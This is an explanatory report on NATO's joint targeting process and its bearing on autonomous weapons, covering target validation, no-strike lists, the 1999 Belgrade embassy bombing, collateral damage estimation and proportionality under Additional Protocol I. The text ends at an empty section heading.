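# Human decisions in NATO's targeting process and their bearing on autonomous weapons

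## Joint targeting, autonomous weapons and the law of attack

Joint targeting is the process by which NATO's armed forces choose targets, rank them and match a response to each one. Politicians, commanders, intelligence analysts and lawyers all make decisions in it, usually well before anyone fires a weapon. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, after a person has switched it on, can find and attack a target with no further human decision. Both subjects bear on a dispute about who decides to use lethal force. When such a weapon homes in on a particular radar or vehicle, a person may not have picked out that object. But many people have already decided that objects of that kind are worth destroying, in that area, with that weapon and at some accepted risk to civilians. Governments, campaigners and military lawyers disagree about whether those earlier decisions are enough.

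In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, the legal researcher Ekelhof (2018) argues that nobody can tell what a new technology takes away from human decision-makers without first knowing what they decide. She therefore objects to starting with the weapon, as public debate tends to do. She attended targeting courses, wargames and exercises, spoke with more than fifty military practitioners, and concluded that people exercise control throughout the targeting process. Her starting point seems right, but people can make many decisions about an attack without making the one that matters most.

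### Targets and joint targeting

*Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (AJP-3.9, 2021) is NATO's governing text on targeting and follows editions issued in 2008 and 2016. It defines a target as an area, structure, object, person or group of people against which forces could use a lethal or non-lethal capability to produce a particular physical or psychological effect. A person's state of mind can also be a target, so planners may aim to change a militia leader's attitude. Staff sort targets into five types: facilities, individuals, virtual entities, equipment and organisations. An ammunition depot is a facility, a missile launcher is equipment, and the software that controls an industrial plant is a virtual entity.

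The United States recorded a reservation to this definition. American doctrine defines a target more narrowly, as an entity or object that performs a function for the threat, and the United States reserved the right to follow that doctrine in coalition operations.

Joint targeting means selecting and prioritising targets and matching responses to them in order to meet the commander's objectives. (It is "joint" when at least two services, such as an army and an air force, take part.) The response may be a bomb, but it may also be a message, electronic jamming, a cyber operation or an arrest. NATO's political leadership approves target sets, which are broad groups of related targets. NATO's illustrative list of these sets includes air defence forces and electric power, but also friendly or neutral media and the general public. Bombing the general public would be unlawful, so its inclusion makes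 sense only because so much of joint targeting consists of persuasion and other non-lethal work. The doctrine warns that even non-lethal work can lead to deaths, for example when a psychological operation sets off riots.

Designating something as a target does not authorise an attack on it. NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement, whatever list the target is on. Its targeting doctrine excludes close combat and does not limit self-defence, so a patrol returning fire in an ambush does not go through the targeting cycle. Arguments that rely on NATO's many layers of decision therefore apply best to planned strikes and rather poorly to firefights.

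### The people and the phases

Three levels of command share the work of targeting. At the strategic level, the North Atlantic Council, made up of the member states' permanent representatives, sets an operation's political objectives. It also approves the target sets and the rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where, how and against whom forces may use force. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who heads NATO's military operations, turns the Council's direction into military guidance and proposes the target sets.

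At the operational level, a joint task force commander (called the joint force commander in older texts, including Ekelhof's) runs the operation and approves the joint prioritised target list, which is a formal order to subordinate commanders to engage the targets on it. At the tactical level, the subordinate component commands for air, land, maritime and special operations forces nominate targets of their own and carry out the attacks.

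The task force commander relies on a targeting staff that includes at least intelligence officers, operations officers and a legal adviser. Intelligence staff work out what a potential target is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. Operations staff lead the check on whether it belongs on a list. Legal advisers review targets against the law and the limits of the commander's own authority. They only advise, because NATO makes commanders responsible for targeting. NATO also wants formal records of commanders' decisions and the advice they received.

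Ekelhof roughly estimated that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. By that estimate, most of the human work takes place far from the firing of a weapon, in the same branches where she saw militaries first adopting artificial intelligence.

The joint targeting cycle has six phases.

| Phase | NATO's name for it | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commander's intent, objectives and targeting guidance | Targeting annex to the operation plan |
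| 2 | Target development | Lists of validated targets |
| 3 | Capabilities analysis | Draft joint prioritised target list |
| 4 | Commander's decision, force planning and assignment | Approved joint prioritised target list |
| 5 | Mission planning and force execution | Orders to the component commands |
| 6 | Assessment | Findings on effects and advice on re-engagement |

The cycle's phases are numbered, but Ekelhof found that in practice they overlap and staffs work back and forth between them.

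### What makes a weapon autonomous

This report's key definition comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted by the defence technology news site DefenseScoop (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department had kept its 2012 definition.

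Campaigners for a treaty disagree with the Pentagon about a great deal, but they define autonomous weapons by nearly the same test. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, describes systems that select and engage targets on the basis of sensor processing rather than human input. Others use the term more loosely. A contributor to the legal forum Just Security complained in July 2026 that it had no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate it with related terms, such as semi-autonomous and operator-supervised systems.

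A weapon is autonomous because of how it functions, and it need not look like a robot or use artificial intelligence. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), its distinguishing feature in practice is that the person who activates it may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when or where. The Israeli Harpy is a standard example. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until its sensor detects an enemy radar's emissions, and then it dives on the radar.

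Remotely piloted drones, guided missiles and decision-support software are often discussed alongside autonomous weapons. The crew of a remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper watches its video from the ground, chooses the target and fires. A guided missile such as the Tomahawk steers itself, sometimes for more than a thousand kilometres, to a target that people have selected. American policy classes such weapons separately, as semi-autonomous. Decision-support software finds, ranks or proposes targets but does not attack them. Journalists have reported that the Israeli military used two such programs, Lavender and The Gospel, to identify suspected targets in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) rightly warns readers not to confuse these programs with weapons that carry out attacks themselves. A person still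 has to act on the software's list before a strike, though a hurried approval may not be much of a safeguard.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "select". In the American definition it means choosing the particular object that the weapon will hit. In NATO's process people select in several steps. The Council approves air defences as a target set, analysts identify one radar among them, and a commander puts that radar on a list. Ekelhof therefore objected to debates that treat target selection as a function of the weapon, since staffs consider it in several phases and often without a weapon in mind. Her point can support or weaken the claim that people selected the target, depending on the launch. The definition of an autonomous weapon covers a Harpy launch in either case. An officer who sends one against an air defence site that analysts have mapped and watched has already done most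 of the selecting, while an officer who sends one over a wide area on a guess has done very little.

### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the sequence of detecting a target, deciding to attack it and firing. With a person in the loop, the weapon fires only after that person acts, as with the Reaper and its crew. With a person on the loop, the weapon can select and engage targets by itself while the person watches and can override it, as when a warship's crew leaves a Phalanx gun in automatic mode against incoming missiles. With a person out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon or can intervene after activation, as when a crew has launched a Harpy. The American definition covers both the Phalanx and the Harpy, because it expressly includes systems that operators supervise and can override.

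Phrases such as "human in the loop" are more common in debate than in policy. Before the 2023 revision of the US Department of Defense's autonomous weapons policy, the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase appeared nowhere in it. The policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, but it did require a rigorous senior review for most such weapons. The department asks instead for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

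NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report, says that the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting in April 2026. The doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop, who initiates actions, and refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". This is compatible with the doctrine, which describes AI initiating actions only as a future possibility, but the official did not specify which decisions are critical.

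A further difficulty is that these terms depend on which steps the loop includes. An analyst who validated a target two weeks ago is outside a loop that consists of detecting and firing, but well inside NATO's targeting cycle.

### The rules that govern an attack

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons. The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which states adopted in 1977 for international armed conflicts. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". NATO's joint targeting also includes leaflets and broadcasts, which are not acts of violence, so the rules on attack govern only part of it. Defensive fire is also an attack under this definition, so a ship's crew that lets an automatic gun shoot down an enemy aircraft has carried out an attack, even if the aircraft was about to bomb the ship.

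The rule of **distinction** in Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks. It also forbids attacks on civilians, except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances ruling at the time. A bridge can therefore cease to be a military objective once the army that needed it has gone, and a longer gap between a human decision and the strike leaves more time for such changes.

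**Proportionality** governs attacks on lawful objectives. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Compliance depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on the outcome. The article sets no numerical threshold for "excessive", so somebody has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage without a common unit.

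Article 57 requires **precautions** in attack. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. NATO takes "feasible" to mean practicable, given all the circumstances and the information reasonably available at the time. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive, a duty that is hard to fulfil with a weapon that nobody can recall.

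The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. It accepts distinction, proportionality and precautions as binding customary law, but disagrees with its allies on particular points. When NATO adopted its current doctrine, the United States objected to the passage requiring forces, in case of doubt, to presume that a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action. It maintained that customary law contained no such presumption. The Department of Defense moved somewhat closer to its allies' position in July 2023, when it revised its *Law of War Manual* to have commanders presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

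No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, they agreed to spend two years developing an instrument (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026) but gave no mandate for a binding treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity, since 163 states in a United Nations committee had backed negotiations the month before. The expert group that will draft the instrument will also recommend whether it should be legally binding.

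## How people choose and validate a target

Politicians first decide the purpose of a NATO operation and the broad kinds of target that serve it. In phase 1 of the targeting cycle, the task force commander turns those decisions into objectives and limits. In phase 2, intelligence and operations staff look for particular targets that fit them.

### From political aims to target sets

Before targeting starts, the North Atlantic Council must decide to intervene and issue an initiating directive. The Council then sets the military objectives, the end state its members want and any limits on the operation. Ekelhof describes this guidance as a mix of diplomatic, economic and military considerations, often very broad and vague.

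Staff at the Supreme Allied Commander Europe's headquarters draft proposals for target sets with the task force, and the Supreme Commander endorses them. The proposals then go through the Military Committee, NATO's senior military body, to the Council for approval. The Council may attach conditions and require some engagements to come back to it for a decision. If the task force later needs a target set that nobody foresaw, the request takes the same route, and nobody may authorise action against those targets until the Council approves it.

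NATO's doctrine gives 24 illustrative target sets for an operation against a state, and these sets do not distinguish between military and civilian facilities. Even if the Council has approved "electric power", a civilian power station must therefore have become a military objective before it can lawfully be attacked. The Council's approval mainly limits what forces may attack. A radar in an approved set can still fail every later check, but a fuel depot outside the approved sets cannot be attacked, except in self-defence, until the Council adds a set that includes it.

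### What the commander must make explicit

In phase 1, the task force commander has to state what the force is to achieve, in what circumstances and within what limits. The results have to be observable, measurable and achievable.

In an invented example, the Council has ordered NATO to protect relief flights into a besieged region. A hostile neighbouring state has mobile radars that can guide missiles onto the aircraft. The commander's objective might be to make a particular air corridor safe for transport aircraft within five days. The circumstances in which forces may act against a radar might be that the Council has authorised the operation to begin and the radar can cover the corridor. The limits might exclude civil air traffic control equipment and everything beyond a certain river.

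The commander also needs two kinds of measure. A measure of performance shows whether the force carried out its task, for example by counting the radars it disabled. A measure of effectiveness shows whether the task achieved its purpose, for example by recording whether radars still track relief aircraft. A force could do well on the first and badly on the second if it kept destroying radars that did not cover the corridor.

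An order just to "weaken enemy air defences" would leave analysts to guess which radars mattered. Ekelhof cites a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff caught up in daily routine can lose sight of objectives, and operations then become "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy". She also notes that the commander's guidance can be no clearer than the political objectives behind it.

The commander writes the guidance with the headquarters and the component commands, which exchange drafts so that the air component, for instance, can work out its own objectives and suggest targets that support them. The main product is Annex II to the operation plan, which covers targeting. It names who may validate targets and who may approve engagements. It also sets out the approved target sets, the standard for positive identification, the criteria for restricted and protected targets, and the method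 for estimating collateral damage. Some of what later looks like a judgment about one radar is therefore a rule written before anyone found the radar.

### Finding the targets that matter

Phase 2 begins with target system analysis, in which analysts study how an enemy system works, what it depends on and where it is vulnerable. An air-defence system, for example, includes surveillance radars, command posts, missile launchers, communications and fuel supplies. Analysts break the system into components, the components into individual targets, and each target into elements, such as a radar's antenna, generator and control cabin. An element is critical if the target cannot perform its main function without it.

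The analysis matters because an object's importance may depend on its connections. A modest radar that supplies data to six missile batteries may matter more than a powerful one that supplies none. The 2016 edition of NATO's doctrine distinguished between high-value targets, which are critical to the opponent, and high pay-off targets, which are high-value targets that also offer NATO's own forces a disproportionate advantage if they can influence them. In the relief operation, the radar guarding the enemy's capital might be a high-value target but not a high pay-off one.

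Ekelhof reports that a full system analysis can take many months and may need expertise that military staffs lack. In her example of an oil refinery, a bomb on the wrong point could start a large fire, endanger the population and ruin the plant beyond repair. A targeteer reminded her that "you buy what you break". Striking the refinery by non-lethal means would avoid some of this damage, but would require experts in both refineries and non-lethal targeting, and she found the latter relatively rare in NATO.

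Staffs would therefore like to start in peacetime, but analysing a country's targets is politically sensitive when NATO is not in conflict with it. According to Ekelhof, member states overestimated their targeting capacity in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. They ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks. After that, a force mostly reacts to targets as they appear, and its staff have less time for the checks that make up the rest of phase 2.

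NATO has since set up a Centralised Targeting Capacity at RAF Molesworth in England, which produces system analyses and target folders both in peacetime and during operations. A strategic board at the Supreme Commander's headquarters decides which countries or regions it works on and can halt the work. The new capacity should ease the shortage, though NATO's doctrine is inconsistent about whether the final stage of target development can take place in peacetime or must wait until a crisis is declared.

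### One radar, from first report to validation

In the invented operation, a reconnaissance aircraft picks up signals from a truck-mounted radar near a village. An analyst in the air component opens an electronic folder on the radar. At this point the radar is an entity of interest, and nobody has decided that it is a target.

**Basic development** records the radar's identity, location, function, significance and description. Intelligence analysts make these judgments. They may finish quickly with an obvious military object, but a complicated one, or one close to civilian buildings, takes more time and more intelligence collection. The radar goes no further if the analysts cannot tell what it is. It also stops here, at least for now, if it doesn't belong to an approved target set.

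In **intermediate development**, analysts complete their account of what the radar does by estimating what the enemy's air defences would lose without it and how the enemy might make up the loss. If a second radar covers the same stretch of the corridor, destroying the first may achieve almost nothing. The analysts might then develop the two together or drop both.

**Quality control** checks the intelligence itself. Intelligence staff at least one level of command above the task force coordinate it and seek agreement among a wider group of analysts about what the target does. For example, a signals specialist might point out that the target's emissions match a decoy, and the folder would go back for more work. Member states may also run their own checks before they nominate a target. Ekelhof, describing an earlier version of the process, calls a very similar check "vetting". The 2021 edition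 drops that word on the grounds that vetting is a national responsibility.

If the radar on the **candidate target list** meets the standards in Annex II, it is ready for validation. Being on the list does not authorise anyone to attack it.

During **validation**, operations staff take over the lead from intelligence staff. The task force commander or a delegate chairs the Target Validation Board, with support from intelligence, operations and legal staff. The board must confirm that action against the radar would serve the commander's objectives and intended effects, that it would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and that the sources behind the target folder are accurate and credible. According to Ekelhof, staff also ask whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive, what harm to civilians is likely, and what would happen if the target were left alone. They also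 check for conflicts with other operations, so that the air force does not destroy a radar whose signals another unit is exploiting.

Any of these questions can prevent the radar from being validated as a target. A legal adviser can ask for more intelligence before giving an opinion, and the chair can refuse or postpone validation. NATO also brings in a gender adviser, who analyses how an action might affect women and men differently. The United States recorded a reservation against requiring that review because its own process relies on intelligence, operations and legal staff.

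**Advanced development** supplies the information a weapon crew needs, including precisely measured coordinates, which weapons are suitable and an estimate of collateral damage. Most of this work belongs to phase 3. NATO cannot measure target coordinates to this standard itself and relies on member states. If the radar moved during this work, its coordinates would be useless even though its function had been identified correctly. Positive identification covers both function and location, so validating a mobile target establishes less than validating a bridge, which stays where it is.

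### The lists, and what they permit

Once the board has validated the radar, staff place it on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if attacks on it need special limits. If the truck turned out to carry a civil weather radar, it might belong on the no-strike list instead.

| List | What it contains | What it means for forces |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate target list | Entities in development that nobody has validated | They may gather intelligence, but have no valid target yet |
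| Joint target list | Validated targets | They may plan and nominate, but need separate approval to attack |
| Restricted target list | Validated targets with limits on when, how or whether to act | They must obey the limits until the responsible authority lifts them |
| No-strike list | Entities that law or policy protects | They must not attack unless the entity has lost its protection |

A *potential target* is one that staff are still investigating. A *valid target* has passed the checks on purpose, law and intelligence. A *target approved for attack* is a valid target that someone with target engagement authority has cleared for engagement, normally after the commander has approved the prioritised list. The joint target list may include targets that nobody has yet decided to strike, though people outside the military often take "on the target list" to mean "approved for attack".

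A restricted target is still valid. Whoever restricts it must specify exactly what is forbidden, how long the restriction lasts and who may lift it. A radar, for example, might be off limits while children are in a nearby school, or while NATO is learning from its signals. If the Council or the Supreme Commander has classed the radar as sensitive, a higher authority has to decide whether to attack it.

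The no-strike list includes entries protected by law and others protected only by policy. Germany objected to the 2016 edition's wording on the list because attacking an entry listed only for policy reasons would not necessarily break the law. The 2021 edition accordingly says that attacking a listed entry *may* violate the law or other rules, depending on why it is listed.

A harder disagreement concerns buildings with two uses. Under the 2021 doctrine, an empty hospital that houses an enemy command post can lose its place on the no-strike list, but one that still treats patients stays protected and counts as dual-use. The United States rejected this passage, arguing that an object either is a military objective or is not, and that the doctrine would let an enemy shield a command post by leaving a few wards open. In the American view, the commander would still have to consider the patients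 when weighing proportionality, but the building would have lost its immunity. Lawyers from two allied countries could therefore read the same target folder and disagree about whether the hospital belongs on the no-strike list.

### How much of target selection comes before the weapon

Phase 2 is Ekelhof's main evidence against treating target selection as a function of the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross and others had treated it that way when they called selecting and attacking targets a weapon's "critical functions". By the time a crew launches a weapon in phase 5, people have already chosen the target set, analysed the system, identified the object and checked it.

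Besides published doctrine, she draws on interviews with practitioners from several countries, including targeteers, planners, intelligence officers, weapons specialists, commanders and legal advisers. Their accounts are good evidence of how staffs understand their own process, but weaker evidence of how well staffs perform it in war, since she did not follow real strikes or count errors. The Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned the research, and the defence ministry cleared the information for release. Neither fact discredits her account, but readers cannot check the anonymous interviews.

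She limited her analysis mainly to deliberate targeting, in which staff have time to develop a target, and left out self-defence. Dynamic targeting uses the same steps in less time. If the invented radar first appeared an hour before a relief flight, the staff might have to develop and validate it as a target within that hour. People would still have selected it before launch, but with far less information.

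Ekelhof's description of phase 2 no longer matches the doctrine in one respect. She worked from a version of AJP-3.9 that her notes date to 2015, and she describes phase 2 as analysis, vetting, validation, nomination and prioritisation, with the joint prioritised target list as its main product. In the 2021 edition, phase 2 ends with validated targets on the joint or restricted list and protected entities on the no-strike list, and the prioritised list belongs to phases 3 and 4. A reader who used her article as a guide to current procedure would therefore place the commander's approval too early. The change does not undermine her main point, because the approval still comes before the launch.

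### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Validation is easiest when an object is plainly military, as a truck-mounted air-defence radar normally is. A radar at a civilian airport is harder to validate. It may guide passenger aircraft in the morning and pass data to missile batteries in the afternoon, or analysts may only suspect that it passes data to the batteries.

When there is such doubt, NATO's doctrine presumes civilian use, so the airport radar stays off the joint target list unless intelligence shows that it has a military use. The rule follows Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, which gives places of worship, houses and schools as examples of objects normally used for civilian purposes.

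The United States denies that customary law contains any such presumption for objects or persons. In its formal reservation, it also objected on practical grounds that a presumption might require "a degree of certainty that would not account for the realities of combat". A commander under fire rarely has complete information, and if any remaining uncertainty prohibited an attack, an enemy would benefit from hiding military equipment in civilian places.

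The argument for the presumption is that somebody has to bear the risk of a mistake, and NATO can collect more intelligence or wait, while civilians in the airport's control tower cannot send NATO evidence about how their radar works. If the evidence is evenly balanced and no presumption applies, staff who badly want the target may find it easy to decide to attack.

Neither the doctrine nor the reservation specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. The American objection is strong if any doubt is enough, because hardly any intelligence is certain, but if the doubt must be substantial, the rule requires little more than a careful commander would do anyway. NATO's doctrine points towards the second reading, since it describes positive identification as giving "reasonable certainty" that something is a valid military objective, which allows for some doubt. The Pentagon's 2023 revision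 of its law of war manual narrowed the difference further, but the two sides could still disagree about the airport radar if the available information pointed weakly towards military use.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured about twenty other people. They worked properly and hit the coordinates the crew had received, but the people who prepared the strike had made a mistake.

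In June 1999, Thomas Pickering, an American under secretary of state, gave the Chinese government a detailed account of the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, gave another to the House intelligence committee in July. According to both accounts, the CIA had meant to nominate the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that traded in arms. The headquarters stood about 300 metres from the embassy.

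The CIA had the directorate's correct street address but needed coordinates. Its staff consulted three maps, dated 1989, 1996 and 1997, but none marked the directorate or showed the embassy's current location. An intelligence officer then estimated the position by comparing the address with street numbers on parallel roads, a land-navigation technique that soldiers learn for finding approximate locations. The technique led him to the wrong building, and Tenet told the committee that it was unsuitable for precision targeting.

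The no-strike check should have caught this. But China had moved its embassy to that site in 1996, and the American military and intelligence databases still listed it at its former address in another part of the city. American diplomats had visited the new building, but nobody had made sure the databases were updated. Analysts saw no flag or other marking in satellite images that identified the building as an embassy.

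Reviewers later in the process looked at the target's military value and the likely harm to civilians, but largely assumed that its location was correct. Staff at the US European Command compared the coordinates with a database, but its entry came from the same work on the target, so the check was circular, as Pickering acknowledged. One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the directorate's headquarters and telephoned colleagues to say so, but the strike went ahead.

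China rejected the explanation and found it hard to believe that so many checks could fail at once. The accounts came from the government that had made the mistake, and outsiders could not examine all the evidence behind them. But the accounts are specific and unflattering, and the CIA later dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. The errors they describe also explain why the checks failed together, because the reviewers were relying on the same faulty information.

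In NATO's current process, the mistake would fall under basic development, when an analyst records where a target is. A validation board could have soundly judged the arms agency to be a lawful and useful target and still sent the bomber to the embassy. More precise measurement in advanced development would only have produced more accurate coordinates for the wrong building. Today, quality control above the task force is the step most likely to catch such an error, provided the people doing it have their own source, such as a recent visitor or an up-to-date diplomatic list.

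The no-strike list still has some of the old weakness, because NATO initially draws its entries from the same integrated database that supplies potential targets. NATO constantly reviews the database, but if an embassy moves and nobody updates its entry, the list will cover the old building instead of the new one, and every official who consults it will see the same wrong address.

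## How people weigh civilian harm and approve a strike

After a target is validated, people still have to decide how to attack it and how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Staff work on these questions in phase 3, which NATO calls capabilities analysis, and the task force commander decides them in phase 4.

### Matching a weapon to a target

Suppose the enemy's radars in the invented relief operation report to a command post in a concrete building at the edge of a town. The post directs missiles at relief aircraft, and the validation board has put it on the joint target list. An apartment block stands 40 metres away.

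The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013), a US doctrine since replaced, breaks phase 3 into four steps. Staff look for the target's vulnerable points, match capabilities to them, check which options are feasible and estimate the effects. They should start from the effect the commander wants rather than the weapons at hand. A bomb could wreck the command post's control room, but jamming its radio links for five days might protect the aircraft just as well. NATO's information staff also review the proposals and may suggest another option if an attack would give the enemy useful propaganda.

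If staff choose a bomb, they have to work out which type, how many, where to aim and when it should explode. This is weaponeering, which Ekelhof defines as determining how much of a particular means, lethal or non-lethal, will produce the desired effect. Suppose a 900-kilogram bomb has a 90 percent chance of wrecking the control room and a 225-kilogram bomb has a 60 percent chance. Two of the smaller bombs would have an 84 percent chance (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) if their failures were independent, but both would miss if the coordinates were wrong, as in Belgrade.

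Collateral damage estimation covers the likely harm to people and property around the target. It often conflicts with weaponeering, since a heavier bomb is more likely to destroy a command post but also more likely to hurt people in a nearby apartment block. Commanders also have to consider the risk to their own forces, because dropping two small bombs instead of a heavy one may require a second pass over enemy missiles.

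NATO depends on its members for both tasks. The states that use a weapon usually keep the detailed data on it, and staff from other countries may not have access. The unit that carries out the attack may also repeat the weaponeering to suit the bombs it has.

### The American estimation method

NATO has no method of its own for estimating collateral damage. Its staff use the American method, set out in instruction CJCSI 3160.01, unless an operation's targeting directive names another. The current edition of the instruction dates from July 2024, and analysts qualify in a five-day course, according to a syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026). An earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), is public, though some details may have changed since. Members may also have national doctrine, such as *Collateral Damage Estimation*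 (2014) from CICDE, the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre.

The method is based on a distance called the collateral effects radius, which specialists calculate for each munition from weapon tests, combat observations and computer models. It covers the reach of the warhead's main effects plus an allowance for error. Bombs can land away from the aim point, and the recorded coordinates can differ from the target's true position. Specialists express each error as the radius of a circle that should contain 90 percent of cases, and combine the two by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, errors of 6 and 8 metres give a total of 10 metres.

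An analyst draws the effects radius around the aimpoint or the target's outline and checks whether any civilian buildings or other protected objects lie inside it. If none do, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops, though the attack must follow that level's restrictions. If any do, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next of five levels, which uses more detailed information and places tighter restrictions on the weapon.

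| Level | Name | Test for a "low" estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial analysis | Under 10 percent chance of serious wounds to an unprotected person at any protected object |
| 2 | General analysis for precision-guided munitions | Same |
| 3 | Weaponeering analysis | Same |
| 4 | Refined analysis | Under 1 percent structural damage to nearby buildings from the blast |
| 5 | Casualty analysis | Estimated civilian casualties within the operation's limit |

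At the first three levels, the analyst assumes a person standing on open ground in a summer-weight uniform. At level 4 the analyst assesses buildings instead, assuming that civilians will be indoors and that falling structures and debris will cause most deaths and injuries. A guided bomb must then normally explode inside the target building or underground, so that walls or soil absorb the fragments. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged that nobody had characterised the effects of debris thrown out by the blast, although forces had found it to be a significant danger in operations.

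At level 5, the analyst estimates casualties from population density tables and any intelligence on how people use the buildings, so the estimate can only be as current as that information. The 2009 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* limited the age of the imagery to 90 days, or 180 if nothing suggested that the area had changed, but a family can move into an empty building in much less time.

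### A worked illustration

The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose the task force commander may approve an attack on the command post if the estimate is three or fewer civilian casualties, and staff compare four plans.

| Plan | Effects radius | Apartment block, 40 m away | Estimated civilian casualties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 900 kg bomb, explodes on impact, at night | 200 m | Inside | Not yet estimated | Level 3, high |
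| B: same bomb, delayed fuze, at night | 60 m | Inside | 6 | Level 5, high |
| C: same bomb, delayed fuze, at midday | 60 m | Inside | 2 | Level 5, low |
| D: 225 kg bomb, delayed fuze, at any hour | 35 m | Outside | Not required | Level 4, low |

In plan A, the apartment block is well inside the radius, so the analyst moves to level 4 and tries a delayed fuze. In plan B, the delayed fuze cuts the radius to 60 metres, but the block is still inside it, so the analyst has to estimate casualties. The exposed part of the block has 600 square metres of floor. At night there are five people per 100 square metres, or 30 people in total. If one in five would be killed or injured, the estimate is six casualties.

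Six is above the task force commander's limit of three, so the commander cannot approve plan B. The case has to go to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who may approve it, reject it or refer it to the North Atlantic Council.

At midday only ten people are at home in the exposed part of the block, so the casualty estimate for plan C falls to two, which is low enough for the task force commander to decide. Plan D needs no casualty estimate, but its one small bomb has only a 60 percent chance of success.

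However, the midday figure may be misleading because the method does not count people whose presence nobody can reasonably predict, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. More of them are likely to be nearby at midday, so plan C could hurt more people than plan B despite its lower estimate. Analysts should study the area's daily routines, but doing so would reveal a regular market, not a family walking past.

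Staff have other ways to reduce the harm. The aircraft can approach from a direction chosen so that most fragments fly away from the apartment block, or the crew can aim at the far side of the command post. Analysts can also account for a wall or another building that would shield the block. A fuze that sets the bomb off in the air reduces blast damage to buildings but throws more fragments at anyone outdoors.

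American forces used to call a limit like the one in this example a non-combatant casualty cutoff value. The United States dropped the value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that without such a figure nothing forces commanders to discuss what level of civilian casualties is acceptable. The Department of Defense replied that its estimation process was rigorous and routinely updated. NATO's 2021 doctrine still provides for a casualty threshold. Holewinski's argument is persuasive as long as staff treat the figure as a reason to stop and think, but they may come to treat any number of casualties below it as acceptable.

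### Why the estimate does not settle proportionality

Even a careful estimate can be wrong. The American method assumes that weapons and their guidance systems work as designed, and it does not account for secondary explosions, such as ammunition going off inside the command post. It also relies on staff having identified the target correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in 2015 that most incidents of collateral damage resulted from misidentified targets, an error that calculating an effects radius cannot correct. Defense Daily quoted an argument that the model should be recalibrated because overestimates may prevent lawful attacks and underestimates put civilians at risk.

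Even a perfectly accurate estimate would not settle whether an attack was proportionate. The legal test is whether the expected harm is excessive for the military advantage, and the tables contain nothing about that advantage. Suppose plan C really would kill or injure two civilians. Those casualties may well not be excessive if the command post is about to direct missiles at a transport aircraft with eighty people aboard, but they may be if the enemy has moved its controllers elsewhere and left a few clerks behind.

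Neither the casualty estimate nor the casualty limit determines whether an attack is lawful. An attack below the limit may still be excessive, and NATO requires the commander to consider this. The commander lacks the authority to approve an attack above the limit, even though it might be lawful. NATO's doctrine therefore says the estimation method is intended to "aid and not replace" the judgement of the commander who holds target engagement authority.

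Under the American method, forces must answer five questions before any attack. The first four are whether they have positively identified the target, whether anything protected lies within the area the weapon would affect, whether another weapon or method would reduce the harm, and how many civilian casualties would remain. The fifth is whether the harm would be excessive and whether a higher commander has to decide. Calculation helps a great deal with the questions about the weapon and the casualties, but much less with the fifth.

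### Which parts a machine could do

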